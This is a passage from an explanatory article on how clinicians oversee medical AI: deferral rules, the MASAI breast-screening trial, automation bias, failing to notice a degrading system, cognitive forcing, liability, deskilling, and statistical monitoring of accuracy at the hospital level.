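|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the unnecessary treatments caused by wrong predictions, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as they did when shown those predictions. They may have read "defers to you" as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Predictions for the patient's other conditions stayed on the screen and may also have distracted them.

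The overall drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Because the cases without a model always came first, fatigue could explain some of the change. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training might help, though the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

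If the drop in accuracy is real, it can make a deferral rule choose the less accurate party. Suppose the model is right on 58% of some group of decisions. A rule based on the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 62% would defer to them, but they would then be right on 55%.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial divided the cases. Half the women had standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations receiving each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The researchers told the radiologists to recall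 women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The system also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

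| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who didn't have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. These results are strong, and unlike CoDoC's, they come from radiologists who knew about the AI and were making decisions about real patients.

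ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI reduced later diagnoses (interval cancers) by 12%. That is the observed difference, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI-supported screening was better on this measure. It did show that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse, which is what it was designed to test.

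Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early could still help, because many were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Others might never have caused harm. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded surrounding tissue, though none of the increase was in the lowest grade. Sensitivity, as measured here, rises with every extra cancer found, whether or not finding it helps.

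MASAI also can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the cases, because the radiologists had the model's scores and marks as well. The protocol had a radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest scores, and divided cases only by whether they got a second reading. The trial therefore doesn't show that a model can safely decide any of them alone.

In an earlier Stockholm study, AI alone and AI with one radiologist each performed about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because they are short of staff.

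### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, described in Carey's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that AI and radiologists should have separate responsibilities instead of working on the same task together. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI assistance sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes dismiss its valid findings. Separate responsibilities would avoid this problem because radiologists would no longer have to combine the AI's opinion with their own. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists using AI rarely did better than giving the case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, which supports separating the roles.

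The editorial proposes three arrangements. In two of them, either the AI or the doctor starts the work and the other takes over. The third is close to a deferral rule. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, the AI handles some images, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest, depending on how complex and clear each case is.

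Separation removes automation bias from the cases that radiologists read without AI, but the bias remains in the shared cases. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that telling clinicians the AI has left a case to them can also cause a new problem.

Critics also object that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* argues that radiologists' work advising other doctors cannot be reduced to a simple result. A model that handles a case alone may also check only for what it was built to detect. Dvijotham and colleagues note that a radiologist looking for tuberculosis may notice other lung diseases that the screening software doesn't classify. Their comparison didn't count these additional findings, so it probably understates what a patient loses when nobody reads the film.

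Accountability is harder to arrange when no clinician reads the image. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for a human to have the power to overrule the model, but a radiologist can't use that power on an image she never sees. Someone would have to be accountable for the system as a whole. Rajpurkar has suggested independent certification bodies, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. He is also waiting for AI that can do the range of work expected of a senior trainee, which he says doesn't exist yet.

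The most serious objection is that rare errors are hard to detect. Suppose a model reads 80,000 films a year without a radiologist and misses a cancer in 40 of them, or one in 2,000. If radiologists check a random 5%, they will read 4,000 films containing about two of the 40 cancers, and they may miss those as well. To show with 95% confidence that the model's miss rate is below one in 2,000, the hospital would need about 6,000 of these films in a row without a miss, and it would have to follow up the women to confirm that no cancers were missed. Otherwise, it will learn of most misses only when the women develop symptoms.

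Having a radiologist read every film does not fully solve the problem either. In the British eye-tracking study, readers missed most of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked, so a radiologist who glances at a film with a score of 1 may add little protection. Under the arrangement in MASAI, radiologists still read the low-scored films, so a hospital could measure this protection by counting the cancers they find and the healthy women they recall before it decides whether to leave those films to the model.

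## Whether clinicians notice that a system has begun to fail

A deferral rule, like most of the studies described so far, treats the model's accuracy as fixed. In practice, accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from the ones the model learned from, or installs a faulty software update. Hospitals often rely on the clinicians who use the system to notice such a drop. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, points out that this depends on clinicians reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

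To notice that a system is failing, a radiologist has to compare how often it is wrong now with how often it was wrong before, not just judge whether its answer on one film is right. This is difficult because errors are rare, and she may learn about a missed lesion a year later or never. After months of correct answers, she has also learned that checking rarely finds an error.

### What one radiologist could see in 200 films

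A system whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% makes twice as many mistakes, or about 20 in 200 films instead of 10. Suppose a radiologist were told about every mistake and raised the alarm whenever a batch of 200 films contained at least 16. She would raise it for about 86% of batches if accuracy had fallen to 90%, but for fewer than one batch in 20 if it were still 95%.

But she usually knows only about the mistakes she catches. The radiologist in the earlier example catches 40% of them, so after the decline she would see about 8 mistakes instead of 4. If she raises the alarm at 8 or more, she will have about one false alarm in 20 batches and will detect the decline only 55% of the time.

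Even that assumes she keeps a tally and stays as alert as before. If she has come to trust the system and now catches only 20% of its mistakes, she will notice four mistakes per 200 films after the decline, the same number as before.

### An AI that failed in four steps

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether people notice a much larger failure. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. With each recording they saw two visualisations of the sound and a recommendation, supposedly from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations to get worse with each block of ten recordings.

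| Block | AI right | False alarms | Abnormal sounds missed | Recordings the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the pictures also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something had broken. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers.

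The paper calls its participants physicians, but 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Adjusting for work experience didn't change the results. Within each block, everyone heard the same ten recordings in varying order. A pilot study had checked that the four blocks were about equally difficult.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the second group did when answering unaided. The second group's unaided accuracy did not decline significantly across the blocks, so the recommendations must have caused most of the drop.

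Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

The question was yes-or-no and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants were right only when they rejected its recommendation. Their 58% accuracy in that block therefore means that they rejected it on 58% of the recordings. In the first block, the published accuracy implies that they rejected it on 29% at most. Participants overruled the system at least twice as often in the last block as in the first, yet most didn't report that it had got worse.

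They seem to have doubted themselves instead. In the group that answered first, confidence in their first answers fell from block to block, although the answers were no less accurate. This drop was clear by the third block, while trust in the AI was clearly lower only in the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

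A little arithmetic shows that this was not foolish. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of recordings, believes the AI is right on 96%, and assumes that their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

AI right, doctor wrong: 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192

doctor right, AI wrong: 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032

When the doctor and the AI disagree, the odds are therefore 6 to 1 that the AI is right, so each disagreement, taken by itself, looks like the doctor's mistake. She should worry about how often they disagree. They would disagree on about 22% of recordings if the AI were as good as advertised, but on 80% if it were always wrong. She has to count the disagreements to see this, and she has no reason to start if she resolves each one by doubting herself.

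Doctors may do better in practice than in the experiment, where they had no patient to examine and got no feedback on whether an answer was right. In other ways the experiment was easier than practice, because real systems will rarely fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases and the participants had no other patients waiting. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

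### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), most physicians went along with an AI that was wrong even though they received immediate feedback. Lack of feedback therefore may not fully explain the doctors' failure to notice.

The researchers recruited the physicians online and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. Both groups of patients responded identically, so the classification was meaningless. The drug worked in the first experiment but had no effect in the second.

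| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

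In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug more often to patients the AI had labelled as sensitive, and believed it worked better for those patients. In a real clinic, the first experiment's mistake would deprive patients of a useful drug because of a false label, and the second's would lead doctors to keep prescribing a useless one.

The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were nearly the same in the two experiments, and both were close to 70, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by how often people got better after taking it, without asking how many would have recovered anyway. (Some may also have taken "effective" to mean just that.)

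A doctor who acts on a label gathers less of the evidence that could disprove it. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to 27 of the 30 patients labeled "high sensitivity" and so saw what happened without it in only three.

The physicians' trust in the labels was partly defensible. In the first experiment, the average physician could compare recoveries among 27 treated patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly 30 percentage points, so equal recovery rates were only moderate evidence against the AI. The physicians' belief that the useless drug worked is harder to defend, because in the second experiment the average physician left 19 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover.

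Nobody in these experiments saw patients without labels, or with labels from a human source, so the results don't show that the AI's involvement made any difference. An earlier study by the same group found the same pattern among internet users, and it did not attribute the labels to an AI. The physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on whom they treated. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that most doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that doctors facing an invented disease have little else to go on. The labels were also wrong from the first patient, and a classification that became wrong after a year of being right would presumably be harder to doubt.

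### Committing to an answer first

Half of the heart-sound participants answered before seeing the recommendation, a procedure known as cognitive forcing. Some researchers use the term more broadly, for anything that interrupts quick, habitual decisions as people make them. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs are older examples from medicine.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, provided the best-known early support for using cognitive forcing with AI. They recruited 199 people online, showed them pictures of meals, and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In two versions, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these versions added a note when the AI's confidence was low. In the three forcing versions, people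 had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change their answer.

People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with the forcing designs than with the simpler ones, but they still followed some when they would have chosen better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who already enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average, so such a workflow may help a hospital's most careful doctors more than the others.

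The heart-sound experiment found no evidence that answering before seeing the AI's recommendation helped. In the last block, the final answers of participants who answered first were right on 52.08% of recordings, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. The direction of the gap is surprising, but each group had only 24 people. The 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published spread of the scores, is roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, so answering first may have done no harm.

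Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think for themselves, and in this experiment they did. They reached correct answers and then gave them up, as some physicians using CORA did with correct answers they had already recorded. A workflow that forces a doctor to think cannot make her trust her own conclusion. The meal task also differed in that its AI gave reasons a person could check, such as an estimated reduction in carbohydrates, and this may matter. By contrast, a doctor who hears a normal heart and then reads "abnormal" can do little except listen again, with more doubt.

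Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the method may also preserve diagnostic skill, because doctors regularly make assessments unaided. These assessments also provide a record of what doctors thought before the AI influenced them, which a hospital could use to monitor the AI.

### What jurors reward

Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may also protect the doctor in court. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors a hypothetical case. An AI correctly flagged a patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received a blood-thinning drug and then suffered irreversible brain damage. Half of the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and the other half read that the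 radiologist had looked at it both before and after.

In the first group, 106 of 142 jurors (nearly 75%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) in the second. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist, but these figures make it 41% more likely.

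The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the patient suffered the same injury, so the jurors were rewarding the procedure. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a double read shows deliberate professional judgement, whereas a single read can look like passive deference to the machine. This explanation fits poorly because the radiologist overruled the machine, but jurors may simply give credit for visible effort. The article also says the researchers expect double reading to reduce automation bias and presumably make diagnoses more accurate. The heart-sound experiment gives some reason to doubt this. If the doubt is justified, a hospital could lower its legal risk by adopting double reading without catching more of the AI's mistakes.

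Double reading could still help when a system is failing, by making it less risky for radiologists to disagree with the system. In earlier work with the same hypothetical case, the researchers found that jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree, because a wrong disagreement will count against them, and that patients then get unnecessary follow-up tests. A radiologist who suspects that the system has gone wrong takes this risk every time she overrules it. Reading first seems to reduce the risk, although more than half of the jurors still found fault.

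The participants read a short scenario, whereas a jury would hear evidence. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double read would also reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality, which is the more worrying failure for patients.

### Skill and stamina

Clinicians may also become worse at finding lesions themselves after months of supervising a system that finds most of them. This loss of skill will matter most when the system fails.

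The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the video screen, but still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

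The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the rate hadn't changed, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the fall in the detection rate. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. If doctors or schedulers chose simpler cases for these examinations, the rate would fall without any loss of skill. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths, so they may have been hurrying. However, doctors found advanced adenomas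 equally often in both periods.

The later group contained more men than the earlier one (45% versus 38%). Men have more adenomas than women, so this should have raised the detection rate, which makes it harder to attribute the result to differences between the groups.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Reduced attention seems at least as likely an explanation, because doctors used to the AI's marks may search less actively without them. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' gaze travelled less across the screen when such a system was on. If attention is the problem, it might recover quickly once doctors know the AI is off for good, but the study can't show this.

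A longer study from another centre is more reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes this study, which covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients continued to improve, and those below that level showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, takes it as robust evidence against a loss of skill. That conclusion is too strong, because the study was non-randomised and took place at a single centre, its research team included developers of the AI, and its doctors were not beginners. The two studies followed different doctors over very different periods, so they could both be right.

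Patients probably still benefit from the AI while it is working. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of this gap may exist because doctors in the trials had become worse at finding adenomas without AI, though Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without looking closely at how each trial worked.

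Tiredness may affect people within a single shift. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, describes a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several language models. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one of which had the system. Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift lowered the odds of using it by 28%. If that effect is constant, a doctor with a 50% chance of using the system at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

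Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but the figures show only that doctors used the software less as their shifts went on. Late in a shift, they may also have been busier, or finishing with patients for whom they had already made the main decisions. The trial measured whether doctors opened the software, not how carefully they checked its answers. A tired doctor can leave an optional tool closed, which does no harm if she would have managed well without it. If the software automatically puts its answer on every scan, she can save effort only by checking less.

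### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

According to the board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

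The investigation of the Uber test-car crash gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber, which had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber recorded its operators on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings, and it had no adequate measures against the complacency that develops when automation usually works. A radiologist is busier than that operator because she has to act on every film, but a hospital makes a similar mistake if it relies on her vigilance without measuring it.

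### Who sees enough cases

Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share the responsibility, because they can monitor a system across many more cases than any one doctor sees. For example, suppose 30 radiologists each read 200 films a month with the system. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, its mistakes rise from about 300 a month to about 600, an increase that chance could not plausibly explain.

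The hospital doesn't know the right answers either, at least not for months. The easiest check that doesn't require them is to track how often the system reports a disease. Schlicker and colleagues suggest tools that track shifts in prevalence and in patient subgroups. These tools would probably catch a system that suddenly stopped detecting heart murmurs, but they would have missed the failure in Schlicker and colleagues' own experiment, where the AI called six of ten recordings abnormal when it was nearly always right and five of ten when it was always wrong (see the table of blocks).

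Doctors' first answers would have been more informative. If a doctor is right on a share b of cases, the AI is right on a share a, and their errors are unrelated, then on a yes-or-no question they disagree on a share

a·(1 − b) + (1 − a)·b

Radiologists who are right 80% of the time disagree with the AI on 23% of films when its accuracy is 95%, and on 26% when its accuracy falls to 90%. One radiologist reading 200 films would see about 52 disagreements instead of 46, a difference well within the range of chance. A department reading 6,000 films would see about 1,560 instead of 1,380, which is more than chance would be likely to produce.

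Tracking disagreement between radiologists and the AI works properly only if radiologists record an answer before they see the AI's, because their final answers shift towards the AI's once they have seen it. It can also fail if the AI's new mistakes are on films that the radiologists also misread. A rise in disagreement doesn't show whether the AI or the radiologists have got worse. The hospital might have taken on new trainees, for example, so someone would have to review a sample of the disputed films.

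When the right answers become available, a hospital can use them efficiently by keeping a running score. Okumura and colleagues tracked their doctors this way with a method called cumulative summation, which a hospital could also apply to software. The score might rise by 12 points for each mistake and fall by 1 for each right answer, but never below zero. A system that is 95% accurate loses 0.35 points per case on average, so its score stays low. At 90% accuracy, it gains 0.3 points per case on average and reaches an alarm level of 150 after about 500 cases. Reading that many films would take one radiologist two and a half months and the department two or three days.

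Small samples can be falsely reassuring. In the emergency trial, experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be appropriate, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 94.5% to almost 100%. A similar check a month later could easily miss a drop of several percentage points.

Overall figures can also hide a local fault. Suppose one scanner produces 5% of a department's films, and the AI's accuracy on them falls to 50%. Each radiologist will read about ten of those films a month and notice nothing unusual, while accuracy across the department drops by only about two points. A separate count of the 300 films from that scanner would show about 150 mistakes instead of 15. A developer with many customers could also check whether the same scanner model causes trouble elsewhere, or whether the fault began with an update. Doctors would still have to report odd cases, because they know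 things about patients that never reach the monitoring software.

Schlicker and colleagues propose this kind of shared monitoring but did not test it. Uber's unwatched recordings show that collecting the data isn't enough. Someone also needs the authority to switch the system off, and the hospital must then be able to do the work without it. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. If a programme had cut its staff to match, the remaining radiologists would have to do 79% more readings as soon as it turned the AI off.
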